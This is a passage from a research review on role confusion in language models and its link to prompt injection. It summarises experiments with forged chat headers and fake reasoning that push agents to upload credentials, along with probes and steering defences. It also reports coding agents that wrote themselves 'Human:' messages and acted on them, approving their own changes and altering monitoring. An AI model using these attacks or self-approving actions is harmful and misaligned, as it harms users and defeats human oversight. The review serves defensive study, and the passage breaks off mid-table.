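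These experiments measure which instruction a model follows, not whom it identifies as the author. A model that obeys the latest instruction may still have correctly identified that instruction as a saved note.

In one trial, the task is to write the data that a web service returns about its accounts, and the sources differ on how to write the field names. The last column of the table shows "account id" in each style.

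| Source | Message that carries it | Source label | Style requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | System | Operator policy | accountId |
| Repository file | The same system message | Repository configuration | AccountId |
| User | User | None | account-id |
| Tool result | Tool | Returned by the configuration tool | ACCOUNT_ID |
| Saved note | User | Note from an earlier session | account_id |

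The model receives the instructions in the order shown in the table, with the task between the tool result and the saved note. Under the instruction hierarchy, it should use one of the two styles in the system message. Instead, Qwen3-8B, running without reasoning, called the configuration tool again and then wrote the names in capitals with underscores, following the instruction in the tool result.

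The model therefore followed the source with the least authority, but it may not have mistaken the tool for another source. When a model repeats this call, the software returns the same text. The tool's instruction was the most recent one in the input when Qwen3-8B wrote its answer, so a preference for recent instructions would explain the result equally well.

The user is also unlikely to find out that the model has dropped an instruction. When two sources conflicted, at most 2.9% of replies in any configuration mentioned the conflict or hedged.

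### Order within and across messages

Laddha and colleagues tested the effect of message boundaries by making the user's instruction conflict with the saved note. They put both in the same message as the task, or each in its own message before the task, and tried both orders. Models followed whichever came first in 72% to 95% of replies when the two shared a message, but in only 23% to 63% when they were in separate messages. The share fell in all 26 configurations, by 20 to 61 percentage points.

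The instructions had the same words and the user role throughout, so neither style nor role names can explain the change. The models must have responded to the boundary between messages, possibly because people often correct themselves in a new message, whereas a single message has no later turn to override its opening. The result also fits Zhan and colleagues' finding that Qwen3-8B responds mainly to the boundary marker of a forged message. On such a model, a forged boundary may work partly by making an instruction look like the latest message, whoever seems to have sent it.

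The three families differed much more when the instructions were in separate messages. In the table, "operator's instruction" covers both the policy and the repository file, since both are in the system message.

| Share of replies that followed | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first of two instructions in one message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| The first of two instructions in separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
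| The later of two instructions from the user, a tool or a saved note | 69–89% | 60–81% | 51–58% |
| The operator's instruction, sent first, over a later one | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |

Qwen 3 models mostly follow the later message, and putting an instruction in the system message gave it no visible protection. The models still followed an early instruction from the user, a tool or a note 11% to 31% of the time, but they followed an early one from the operator only 6% to 17% of the time. That is even less often than the third row would lead us to expect.

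Message order had little effect on the gpt-oss models, which usually followed the developer message, where their format puts the operator's instructions. This matches their training, in which they learned to rank developer messages above user messages. However, when instructions conflicted, they often responded with a question or did nothing. If those cases count against the operator, the share of conflicts in which the model followed the operator falls from 63% to 35% for gpt-oss-20b and from 76% to 51% for gpt-oss-120b. The larger model's share is still higher than that of Qwen3.5-122B, which is about 30% on the same count.

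Differences in training could explain why Qwen models favor later messages while the model in Wang and colleagues' experiment gave special status to early text. Their model learned from examples in which the user's text was never an instruction, whereas users in ordinary chats often change their requests. The two findings could also be compatible, since a model might treat early text as the system's and still follow a later message.

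The task's position also mattered. On Qwen 3, the later of two instructions had a share 17 to 29 points lower when both came before the task. Laddha and colleagues suggest that an instruction after the task may read as a correction to it.

To test whether the source matters beyond its position, they fitted statistical models to the two-way conflicts and used those models to predict conflicts among three or five sources. Two-way results alone don't determine the outcomes of these larger conflicts. For example, suppose a language model is equally likely to follow source A or B when they conflict, and follows either of them over C 70% of the time. Depending on how its preferences combine, it could follow A in half of the three-way conflicts or in only a fifth.

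Knowing which source sent each instruction, rather than only the order, improved predictions for both gpt-oss models and 10 of the 14 Qwen 3.5 configurations, but for only 3 of the 10 Qwen 3 configurations. The role of position therefore seems to vary between model families, much as Edelman and colleagues found for content and structure cues.

With both orders combined, models followed the user over the tool result in 53% to 79% of replies, and the user's advantage was statistically clear in 20 of the 26 configurations. Part of this advantage was present even without a conflict, since most models were also more likely to carry out an instruction from the user than one from a tool result when nothing opposed it.

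### A system message or a labelled user message

The operator's instructions differ from the others in role as well as position. To separate the effects of role and position, Laddha and colleagues sent the same labelled text either in a real system message or in a user message, before or after an opposing instruction. The table shows how often three of the configurations followed the labelled text, averaged over all task types. For gpt-oss-120b, the real role is developer instead of system.

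| Model | Real role, first | User message, first | Real role, last | User message, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 10% | 37% | 33% | 51% |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning | 22% | 27% | 64% | 63% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75% | 68% | 88% | 54% |

When the policy came first, Qwen3-8B was almost four times as likely to follow it in a user message as in a real system message. Every Qwen configuration showed this pattern, with differences of 5 to 38 points. The gpt-oss models followed both versions at similar rates when the policy came first, but when it came last, they followed it 25 to 33 points more often in a real system message.

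The real role did worst when the task was to call a tool or write a file. For an early policy, it lowered the success rate by 6 to 49 points in all 26 configurations, including both gpt-oss models. All three chat formats put the descriptions of the available tools in the system or developer turn, so a real system message sits beside them, while the labelled user message comes after them. This difference in position is a confound, so the results don't establish that models discount system messages in agent work.

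In tasks about output format, which need no tools, the real role caused no clear drop in any configuration. This suggests that the tool descriptions matter, perhaps because they make the policy harder to notice. But they can't be the whole explanation, because tasks about the order of steps or about refusing an action also come with tools, and in those tasks the developer role raised the operator's success on gpt-oss by 19 to 26 points.

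The results for late messages also limit what one can conclude from Systemness. Ye and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b barely registers a late system message as system text. Yet the same model followed a late developer message 88% of the time, compared with 63% for the same text in a late user message. Ye and colleagues didn't test the developer role, which differs from the system role. Still, position and wording were the same in the developer and user versions, so the role tag must have had a considerable effect on behaviour.

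Most instructions in WhoWins are single lines. For 50 of the scenarios, Laddha and colleagues also wrote realistic surrounding text, including operator prompts of about 200 words with the instruction somewhere in the middle. With this text added, the share of replies that followed an early operator instruction fell from 76% to 46% on gpt-oss-20b and from 85% to 70% on gpt-oss-120b. On the Qwen models, it rose in some configurations and fell in others. The drop on gpt-oss would be expected if operator instructions have less effect farther from the start of a message, but the opposing instructions also had new text around them, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of distance.

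### Labels that claim authority

A label that only names a source may have a small effect. Laddha and colleagues describe an experiment by Liao (2026) with 450 tasks in which an agent chooses its next action. Liao changed only the text that named the source of a statement. This altered 5.4% of the agent's choices when the statement competed with the action the agent would otherwise take, and 1.7% when the statement supported that action.

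Labels that claim authority can have much larger effects. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models pairs of conflicting formatting rules, such as answering in English or in French. When given just one rule, the models followed it 75% to 91% of the time. When the system message and user message gave conflicting rules, they followed only the system message's rule 10% to 46% of the time, depending on the model. According to Laddha and colleagues, the study also found that phrases such as "CEO requires" inside a single user message influenced the models more than the system role did.

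These low rates don't show that the models misidentified the roles. Geng and colleagues found that models were much more likely to follow some rules than others, regardless of which message contained them. A model that nearly always writes in English will break a system rule that requires French, even if it has identified every role correctly.

*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) studied claims of fact instead of instructions. The researchers asked eight models trivia questions and added a note attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source". In every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note changed between 45% and 88% of the answers that were correct without it. In the five open-weight models, a hedged suggestion had the smallest effect and the "verified" wording had the largest, so the claim of authority mattered in addition to the wrong answer itself. In most models,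 a user who claimed to be an expert had less influence than the supposed source.

Kumar and Chopra then looked inside the models for a difference between the two cues. For each cue, they computed the average change it made to the activations, and removed the direction of that change while the model answered. The table shows the resulting change, in percentage points, in the share of wrong answers the models accepted.

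| Model | Direction removed | Change when a source endorsed the answer | Change when a user endorsed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Source | −70 | −17 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | User | −11 | −42 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Source | −78 | +8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | User | −9 | −16 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Source | −64 | −37 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | User | 0 | −34 |

On Qwen and gpt-oss, removing each direction worked best against its own cue, even though the user and source directions were almost parallel, with cosine similarities of at least 0.90. A small difference between directions can therefore greatly affect behaviour. The separation was less complete on OLMo, where removing the source direction reduced deference to users about as much as removing the user direction.

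In a stricter test on the same three models, Kumar and Chopra left the prompt unchanged and shifted the attribution's activations from source-like towards user-like. This removed 55% to 61% of the difference in influence between the two cues. The models thus represent something about who endorses a claim and use it when they answer. That could be the speaker's identity or how reliable the speaker sounds, because the two cues differ in both. Kumar and Chopra acknowledge that their intervention may change more than speaker identity.

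A model could also defer to a "verified source" without misidentifying who wrote the note. It could treat the whole note as part of the user's message and accept the answer because the message cites an authority, just as a person might believe a quotation in a friend's email because of whom it quotes.

### Linking the perceived role to the outcome

Ye and colleagues put one command into 212 framings, and those that named the user as its source produced the highest Userness scores. A typed label can therefore affect whom the model seems to take as the author, as well as how much weight it gives the text.

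Ye and colleagues also tested whether perceived role predicts the outcome of conflicts between system and user instructions. They used 160 of Geng and colleagues' prompts and recorded the activations of gpt-oss-20b before it answered. The ratio of Systemness to Userness predicted, with an AUC of 0.74, whether the user's instruction would override the system's. Prompt length and average activation size were weaker predictors, with AUCs of 0.59 and 0.60.

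The perceived role therefore helps predict which instruction wins, but it leaves much of the variation unexplained, and the correlation doesn't establish causation. The WhoWins trials would allow a closer test because they keep the wording fixed. Researchers could run role probes on them, or ask the models who sent each instruction, and check whether the perceived role changes when the winner does. If a later message wins while the model still attributes both messages correctly, the cause is a preference for recent instructions.

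## Whether a model recognises its own words

Tags and style can suggest that the model wrote a text, just as they can suggest that a user or a tool did. For its own messages, a model may also have evidence in its activations. It computed each word before writing it, so its activations may still show what it was about to write.

### Recognising a style

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, tested whether a small chat model could recognise its own writing. They had the model summarise articles and continue passages, and collected human-written summaries and continuations of the same sources. They showed the model one text and asked whether it had written it, or showed it two and asked which was its own. The texts appeared inside the question, so the role tags didn't show who had written them.

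When shown texts in pairs, the model could tell its own from human ones in all four collections, partly because its texts were usually longer. After the researchers trimmed all texts to the same length, the model could still distinguish its own texts from human ones, but was bad at distinguishing them from other chat models' texts. It may therefore recognise the style of chat assistants in general rather than its own.

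Single texts were harder to identify. The table shows how often the model gave a higher probability of "Yes, I wrote this" to its own text than to the human version, where guessing would give 50%. The base model is the same network before the post-training that turns it into an assistant.

| Texts | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| CNN news summaries | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| BBC one-sentence summaries | 61.0% | 50.3% |
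| Answers based on Wikipedia | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continued passages | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The chat model did better than chance on all but the Wikipedia texts, while the base model did no better than chance on any of them. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the chat model learned what its own output looks like during post-training. This is plausible, though base models are also worse at answering questions of any kind. The chat model didn't seem to use predictability as a cue, because its own texts were generally more predictable to it than human ones, but this had little relation to its answers.

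### A direction for claiming authorship

Ackerman and Panickssery then took 290 pairs that the model had judged correctly and averaged the difference in activations between its own texts and the human-written ones. They removed the parts of this difference that reflected only the form of the answer, such as "A" or "B".

Adding the resulting direction in the middle layers, just before the answer, could make the model claim to have written every text, and subtracting it could make the model deny writing any of them. When asked who had written a news report about election lawsuits, the model normally suggested a journalist, but with the direction added it claimed to have written the report. Adding the direction at layer 16, where it worked best, had no effect on an unrelated yes-or-no task, so it doesn't just make the model agree. Subtracting it had a modest effect on that task.

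The model also seems to use this direction without steering. When the researchers removed it at the answer, the probability that the model claimed to have written a text fell from about 50% to under 30%.

Another test changed the activations only on the text being judged. Adding the direction there made the model more likely to claim the text as its own, so the direction affects how the model reads a text as well as how it answers. Removing the direction had a much smaller effect. It lowered the model's confidence in the right answer in 53% to 58% of trials, where 50% would mean no effect. The model must therefore have other ways to recognise its style.

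The texts that activated the direction most were cheerful and conversational, while those at the opposite end were unpleasant or technical. The direction may therefore largely measure whether a text sounds like an assistant. If so, an imitation would activate it too. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest adding the direction to a model's output and subtracting it from the input to protect against forged replies. This is similar to role embeddings, which add a signal to each token to mark its role.

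### Conflicting results on newer models

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, found that ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, mostly failed to recognise their own text. Each model had written a tenth of the texts, so always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time. The models averaged 82.1% accuracy on texts of about 100 words and 72.3% on texts of about 500. When they had to name the author from a list of all ten, they did about as well as chance. At least 94% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. In their written reasoning, the models often associated good writing with these families.

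In *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026), St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues tested 21 models and attributed much of the disagreement between studies to test design. Models recognise their own text better in a pair than on its own, and they tend to choose whichever text they rate as better. They recognised their own text easily when the alternative came from a weaker model, but did worse than chance against stronger ones. With pairs from equally rated models, 17 of 23 configurations still scored clearly above chance, so quality doesn't explain all of the results.

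St. Amand and colleagues also compared texts quoted in a user message with texts placed in real assistant messages. Accuracy was lower with the assistant tags, and close to chance for single texts. A model that relied entirely on tags would also score 50%, because it would label every text in an assistant message as its own, including those from other models. A low score in this format therefore doesn't distinguish a model that relies on tags from one that can't recognise its own style.

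A little fine-tuning can also change which writing style a model treats as its own. St. Amand and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b to identify a Qwen model's text as its own. When it later ranked answers from several models, it placed Qwen's 1.14 positions higher on average than it had before the training.

A model may fail to report who wrote a text even when its activations contain the evidence. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 write German chat messages in the style of students, then asked them whether a human or an AI had written each message. GPT-5.4 attributed at most 7% of its own messages to an AI, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. Laubrock couldn't probe these closed models, but in six open-weight models, probes separated human from AI text well. The models' answers did not, and often ranked human texts as more likely to be AI-written than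 the AI texts.

In Laubrock's tests, post-training made the open models' answers worse on average, but it seems to have made recognition possible in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The tasks differ because Laubrock asked about AI authorship in general and used some texts designed to sound human. Laubrock also found that 2,000 labelled examples from news texts improved a model's answers on newspapers and textbooks but reversed them on chat messages. Post-training may therefore help or hurt depending on which cues it teaches a model to use.

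### A word placed in the model's mouth

Developers can often write part of a model's reply themselves, which is called prefilling. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) used prefilling to test whether a model checks the words in its reply against its earlier activations. Anthropic first published the experiment in 2025.

Lindsey showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. He forced the reply to be a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually replied that the word was an accident. Lindsey repeated the trial but added a direction representing "bread" to the model's activations on the original sentence, before the forced reply. This time the model often replied that the word was intentional and made up a reason for having thought of it.

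Lindsey compared this with two controls across 50 pairs of sentences and words. The first added the direction for a different word, to test whether any disturbance would have the same effect. The second added the matching direction only after the forced reply, to test whether timing mattered. The matching direction reduced the model's denials significantly more than a random one when Lindsey added it in a range of layers around the middle of the network. Adding it after the reply didn't have a similar effect. Claude Opus 4 gave similarly strong results, and many other Claude models showed a weaker effect.

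The forced word had the same assistant tag and spelling in every condition. Only the earlier activations differed, so neither the tag nor the style can explain the change. The model must have used some measure of how well the word matched those activations.

A model might recognise its own words by comparing them with its predictions. Just before a reply begins, the model computes a prediction of the reply's first word. Later positions can retrieve that prediction through attention and compare it with the word that follows. The word is more likely to be the model's own if it matches the prediction than if it doesn't.

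Lindsey doesn't establish that this is the mechanism. The added direction might instead make the sentence seem related to bread, so that the reply seems to fit when the model reassesses it. Lindsey checked whether the model could still copy the sentence correctly, which helps rule out the direction overwriting the text, but the direction could still have changed the sentence's meaning for the model. Lindsey also warns that the mechanisms behind these results may be shallow and specialised.

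An attacker would find this cue harder to forge than style because they can't write activations directly. But they could still choose text the model was likely to produce anyway, or supply earlier text that makes a particular reply more likely.

A model may also have to judge its old reply without the reasoning that led to it. Edward James Young points out on LessWrong that many chat templates delete a model's earlier reasoning when the user sends a new message. Some newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, keep this reasoning by default.

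### Inserted replies and altered reasoning

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested longer insertions. They asked models to choose between two options, such as indie games and blockbusters, and kept the questions that a model answered consistently across seven wordings. They then inserted text for or against the model's usual choice into its reasoning, the start of its reply or an earlier reply, and asked the model whether any of its text had come from someone else.

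Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions that opposed its choice, depending on where they were, and never denied writing text that was its own. With the most effective prompting, it detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. The researchers couldn't edit Claude's real reasoning, so they put an imitation reasoning block in its visible reply. This unusual format may have made the insertions easier to detect.

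A model can also return to its usual choice without reporting an insertion. Across eight models, detection and this resistance were almost uncorrelated (0.08). When another model rephrased the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models were much more likely to detect it, but there was little consistent effect on resistance. Resistance was far more likely when the inserted text opposed the model's choice than when it supported it, while the effect on detection was smaller. Disagreement with what the model would have said therefore plays some part in detection, as Lindsey's result suggests, but style seems to matter more. A model could also notice the disagreement by answering the question again, without using its earlier activations.

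Accidental cues can make models look more self-aware than they are. In one test on coding transcripts, the testing software had added hidden tags to messages from GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence that it hadn't written the messages, and its answers changed when the researchers removed the tags. Claude Opus 4.6 said "not me" to almost everything in these transcripts, including most of its own successful work. When models only had to continue a conversation in which a reply had been replaced, these two Claude models were the only ones that ever commented on the replacement unprompted.

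Open-weight reasoning models are poor at noticing changes to their reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered half of the reasoning passages they gave to four such models and warned the models that changes were possible. Accuracy was mostly only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, even when the researchers deleted the second half of the reasoning or replaced all of it with another model's. Without the warning, the models did no better than chance.

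The four models were also no better at detecting changes to their own reasoning than changes to another model's. On one set of exam questions, they located an inserted irrelevant step 42.5% to 89.5% of the time but almost never located a paraphrased or missing step. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models notice oddities in any reasoning rather than departures from their own.

If a model takes a passage for its own reasoning, it may not examine it closely. Ye and colleagues give this explanation for why absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones in the reasoning they forged. Their explanation fits Chen and colleagues' finding that models often reject an error more readily when it also appears outside their reasoning.

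### Mistaking its own text for the user's

A model can also mistake its own words for a user's, even without an attacker. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code* (2026), the programmer Gareth Dwyer describes asking Anthropic's coding agent to list the five worst errors in a draft article. The agent listed five, then wrote a message saying that the errors were intentional and that it should publish the draft, which it did. When Dwyer asked about this, the agent insisted that he had written the message.

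Young and a colleague saw something similar with both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 while Claude Code was monitoring training runs on its own. It sometimes wrote itself a message beginning with "Human:" and then acted on it, in some cases by changing how it monitored the runs. Another user reported that the agent asked whether to save some changes to a project and then wrote its own approval. When the user objected, it agreed that the message wasn't theirs and made no changes.

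Ye and colleagues call this role confusion and warn that it is dangerous in agents that need a user's permission for consequential actions, since a model could in effect approve its own requests. The reports are anecdotal, however, and the error could lie in the software around the model. If the software stored the model's text as a user message, the model would be correctly reading a wrong tag. Dwyer (2026), in *Claude mixes up who said what*, at first suspected the software, but later noted reports of similar errors with other models and interfaces, often in conversations near the maximum length.

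The raw token stream would show which explanation is right. If the message has a real user tag, the software probably caused the error. If it is still inside an assistant message, the model treated its own text as the user's, even though the tag was correct and agreement with its activations from generating the text should also have identified it as the author. A typed "Human:" or the wording of the request would then have outweighed both cues.

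## Whether a mistaken source explains obedience

Suppose the travel assistant emails the itinerary, and a role probe shows that the web page's instruction registered as the user's. This alone doesn't show that the assistant obeyed because it mistook the source. It might have obeyed the page anyway, or the wording that raised the probe's score might have made the instruction more effective for some other reason. Ye and colleagues argue that the mistake is the cause. Their main evidence is that gpt-oss-20b obeys injected text more often when that text registers more strongly as a trusted role.

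### Compliance rises with the perceived role

In their first test, Ye and colleagues pooled 626 attempts that used either the original or the reworded versions of their forged reasoning. They grouped the attempts by the CoTness of the forged passage. The attack succeeded 9% of the time in the group with the lowest CoTness and 90% in the group with the highest.

Two separate clusters, one for each style, could produce much the same result. If the lowest group contained only reworded passages and the highest only original ones, success would rise steeply even if CoTness made no difference within either style. Mogford's small replication found that CoTness didn't predict success within a style, so this test may add little to simply comparing the two styles.

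The second test is more informative because the command never changed. An agent had to summarise a web page that contained an instruction to find a file of credentials and upload it. The 212 framings of this instruction were of four kinds:

- 73 stated in plain text where the command came from.
- 42 used message headers from the chat formats of 14 other models.
- 67 used slightly altered headers, with changes such as different capitals or spacing.
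- 30 were controls, with surrounding text that indicated no role.

The experiment had 1,000 trials, each with a randomly chosen framing and one of ten Wikipedia articles. Userness was measured only on the words of the command. The success rate rose from 2% in the lowest-Userness group to 70% in the highest. Higher Userness was associated with more success even among the framings that named the user, so the result doesn't come only from a difference between those framings and the rest.

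Ye and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of success p from the Userness U of the command and the source that the framing names:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = −2.16 + 6.01U + 0.84 (if it names the user) − 0.64 (if it names a tool)

The baseline is a framing that names the assistant. For a framing that names the user, a Userness of 0.1 gives log-odds of −2.16 + 0.60 + 0.84 = −0.72, or a probability of 33%. A Userness of 0.6 gives log-odds of 2.29, or 91%. The table shows the predictions for all three sources.

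| Source named by the framing | Userness 0 | Userness 0.1 | Userness 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 21% | 33% | 91% |
| Assistant | 10% | 17% | 81% |
| Tool | 6% | 10% | 69% |

The relation between Userness and success is clear, but its size is uncertain. In this model, raising Userness by 0.5 multiplies the odds of success by about 20, with a range of about 6 to 70 based on the published standard error. The bottom-right figure is also partly an extrapolation, because framings that name a tool mostly had low Userness.

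### Other ways a framing could work

Ye and colleagues assigned the framings at random, so the differences in success must come from the framings. But randomisation doesn't show that a framing works by changing the perceived role. A header from another chat format may instead make the command look like the latest message, which many of the models that Laddha and colleagues tested favour. A statement that the user wants something may make the command more persuasive, as a "verified source" does, even if the model correctly identifies the statement as part of a web page.

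The regression gives some support to these doubts. At the same Userness, the odds of success are 4.4 times as high for a framing that names the user as for one that names a tool. A 0.25 difference in Userness has an equally large effect. Either the named source affects obedience by a route that the probe doesn't measure, or Userness is a noisy measure of the perceived role and the named source carries some of the information that Userness misses. The data are consistent with both explanations.

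Ye and colleagues' earlier agent test shows that high Userness isn't enough for an attack to succeed. Their ordinary injections, user-like commands without forged reasoning, succeeded 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and at most 2% of the time on the other models. Adding a paragraph of forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%. In the published example, this paragraph follows the command. These models process text from left to right, so the added paragraph can't change the command's activations, and the command's Userness should be the same with or without it.

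At the commands' average Userness of 51%, the regression predicts success of 57% to 85%, depending on the source named, far above 26%. The two tests aren't fully comparable, partly because the user in the earlier one had warned the agent about malicious commands. But that warning shouldn't matter much if the model really mistakes the command for one from its user. More likely, the model was unsure about the source or hesitated to upload credentials no matter who asked. Ye and colleagues think the model would probably refuse the command alone because it conflicts with the original task, and that the forged reasoning leads the model to treat the action as one it has already approved.

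The near-zero rates on the other models are equally hard to interpret, since those models may refuse to upload credentials for anyone.

### Changing the role signal in real attacks

A more direct test is to change the role signal inside the model. In the CounterSteer experiments, this affected obedience in gpt-oss-20b but not in Qwen3-30B. *Readable Before Actionable* goes further, testing a similar role direction on simple tasks and on AgentDojo attacks. It estimates the direction from the difference between commands that a user wanted carried out and the same commands presented as data. Whenever an activation lies further along this direction than is normal for harmless prompts, the method pushes it back.

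On simple tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered attack success from 46% to 26% without reducing accuracy on harmless tasks. In a separate test with six tools, it reduced the use of malicious arguments in tool calls from 88.2% to 12.4%. The role direction can therefore affect obedience.

On AgentDojo, the role direction still predicted whether an attack would succeed, with an AUC of up to 0.835. But pushing along it barely changed attack success, which stayed near its baseline of 34.6% in the messaging environment. Pushing along a different direction, estimated from the successful and failed runs, lowered it to 21.2%. The pattern was the same on Llama-3.1-8B, where attack success was 32.5% without a push, 31.6% with the role direction, 32.1% with a random direction and 19.5% with a direction estimated from outcomes.

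This is a fairly strong reason not to read Ye and colleagues' curves as causal, because a role score can predict the outcome of an attack without controlling it. But it doesn't show that perception is irrelevant, since the direction came from the contrast between wanted commands and data inside user messages, not between a user and a tool. Role directions may also differ between settings. A direction estimated from trusted system text and untrusted retrieved memories cut attacks through an agent's memory from 62.4% to 18.5%, but had little effect on attacks through other channels. If the model had one general sense of who may give instructions, a direction that captured it should have worked across all channels.

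The outcome-based directions also don't establish whether the model obeys because it mistakes the source of the text. They capture whatever differs between runs where the model obeys and runs where it doesn't, which could be the perceived source, the decision to obey or the choice of a particular tool.

### Disobedience without confusion

Researchers can also separate the two failures by studying conflicts between system and user instructions. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible rules, such as writing in the present or the past tense. Given only one of the rules, every model followed it at least 94% of the time. When the two messages conflicted, the share of replies that followed the system message ranged from 10% to 96%.

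They also put both rules in a single user message and measured how often the model followed the first. Subtracting this rate from the system message's share gives the effect of placing a rule in the system role. The effect was +0.45 for Gemma-4-31B and +0.20 for gpt-oss-20b, but −0.15 for Qwen2.5-7B, −0.26 for Llama-3.3-70B and −0.29 for Llama-3.1-8B.

A model that couldn't distinguish a system message from user text should score about zero, because moving the rule wouldn't change its behaviour. The two Llama models have negative scores, so they do respond to the boundary between the messages, but they favour the user. They seem to detect the structure but fail to apply the hierarchy, although they might treat the system message as merely an earlier message, without identifying it as the system's.

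Models can also mention a conflict without resolving it as intended. Gemma-3-27B commented on the contradiction in 34.3% of its replies, far more than any other model, yet placing a rule in the system role had almost no effect on the model (+0.02). Its chat template merges the system text into the user's message, so the input contained little evidence of which text came from the system.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues' probes predicted the winning rule almost as well on Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b as on Llama-3.1-8B, with a balanced accuracy of 0.93 to 0.97 across the three models. (Balanced accuracy gives both outcomes equal weight, so guessing scores 0.5.)

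However, the probes transferred poorly between points in the input. On Qwen and gpt-oss, a probe trained on activations from the end of the system message scored only 0.47 to 0.53 at other points, and probes trained at other points scored near chance at the end of the system message. Probes still worked well at the point where they were trained. At the end of the system message, the model hasn't yet processed the user's rule, so a probe there must rely on the system's rule and its phrasing. These are enough to predict many outcomes without any judgement about roles, because some rules win more often than others.

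The probes also transferred poorly between categories of rule, such as formatting and tone. Their scores averaged 0.50 on Qwen and 0.56 on gpt-oss across categories, compared with 0.68 and 0.65 within a category. If the perceived authority of the two messages determined which one the model obeyed, a probe should find a similar signal whatever the rules were about. The probes seem instead to detect something closer to the outcome of each particular conflict.

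Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, reached a compatible conclusion. Models represented conflicts between the system and the user more strongly than conflicts involving social cues such as authority or consensus, but consistently resolved only the social conflicts. Steering the models with directions derived from the social cues made them follow instructions more, whatever role the instructions came from.

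### Recognising a risk and acting anyway

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it has noticed an injection before obeying it. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this on AgentDojo in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. They trained probes to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection, whether or not the model then obeyed it. On new attacks, tasks and system prompts, the probes had AUCs of 0.93 to 0.98 across eight open-weight models.

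A signal of this kind that a probe can read evidently doesn't protect a model from injections. On Qwen3-8B the probe scored 0.976, but injections succeeded 24.1% of the time. On GLM-5.2 it scored 0.949, and injections succeeded only 0.4% of the time. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) reports a similar gap inside Qwen3-4B. A probe could detect an attack in the early layers, but interventions had almost no effect on whether the model complied until layer 19. That gap alone doesn't rule out that later layers use the early signal.

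This signal is also not the same as knowing who wrote the text. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found that standard probes on Qwen3-8B flagged 98% of harmless text that resembled an injection in applications they had seen in training, and 87% in new ones. A probe may therefore respond to text that looks like an injection even when the model does not represent a threat.

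The model's reasoning is more direct evidence. Dong and colleagues selected 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had just received an injection and the probe had detected it. GPT-5.4 then read the model's reasoning and next action and sorted each turn into one of three classes.

| Reasoning and action | Turns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a risk but didn't defend against it effectively | 298 | 47.0% |
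| Didn't discuss any risk | 196 | 30.9% |
| Decided to resist and took a safe action | 140 | 22.1% |

The largest class is hard to explain by misperception alone, but not all of it comes from successful attacks. The judge saw one turn at a time, and a model that fails to defend itself in one turn may still not complete the attacker's task later. Dong and colleagues report that a safe turn predicted the failure of the whole attack with 92.9% precision and 47.8% recall. If those figures count turns, about 270 of the 634 turns came from attacks that eventually failed, including roughly 140 of the 494 without an effective defence.

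A model can also recognise a risk without identifying the source. The judge counted any mention of malicious instructions, untrusted content or a conflict with the original task as recognising a risk. A model could detect that a request conflicts with its task and still attribute it to a user who had changed their mind.

Dong and colleagues found clearer cases when they tested a defence that starts the model's reasoning with a few sentences saying that the tool content is untrusted and that the model must not carry out tasks from it. On Qwen3-8B this cut attack success from 47.2% to 2.9% in the most difficult settings. In a separate set of 4,260 runs, 108 attacks succeeded despite the reminder. In one, the user had asked for a French restaurant in Paris that was open on Sundays. After the reminder, the model correctly restated the request, compared the restaurants and chose one. It then sent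 the email that the attacker wanted, even though what it took to be its own reasoning gave the correct source for that instruction.

These cases are rare and come from a small model. The reminder's success is also ambiguous. The reminder gives the model both the source of the text and the rule for handling it, so it could fix either failure.

### Signals in successful and failed attacks

If models obey injected text because they mistake who wrote it, role scores should be higher for attacks that succeed than for attacks that fail. Gupta and Tembey tested this for a role probe and four other internal signals on Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. Of the 2,000 injections per model, 800 succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma. The researchers compared the successful and failed injections separately with the same 1,000 harmless prompts.

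The other four signals are how far the model's attention moves from the trusted task to the untrusted text, Dong and colleagues' exposure probe, PIShield (a probe trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones), and a search for attack-related concepts in the activations. The table gives the AUC for telling each group of attacks from harmless prompts.

| Signal | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
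|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention shift | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
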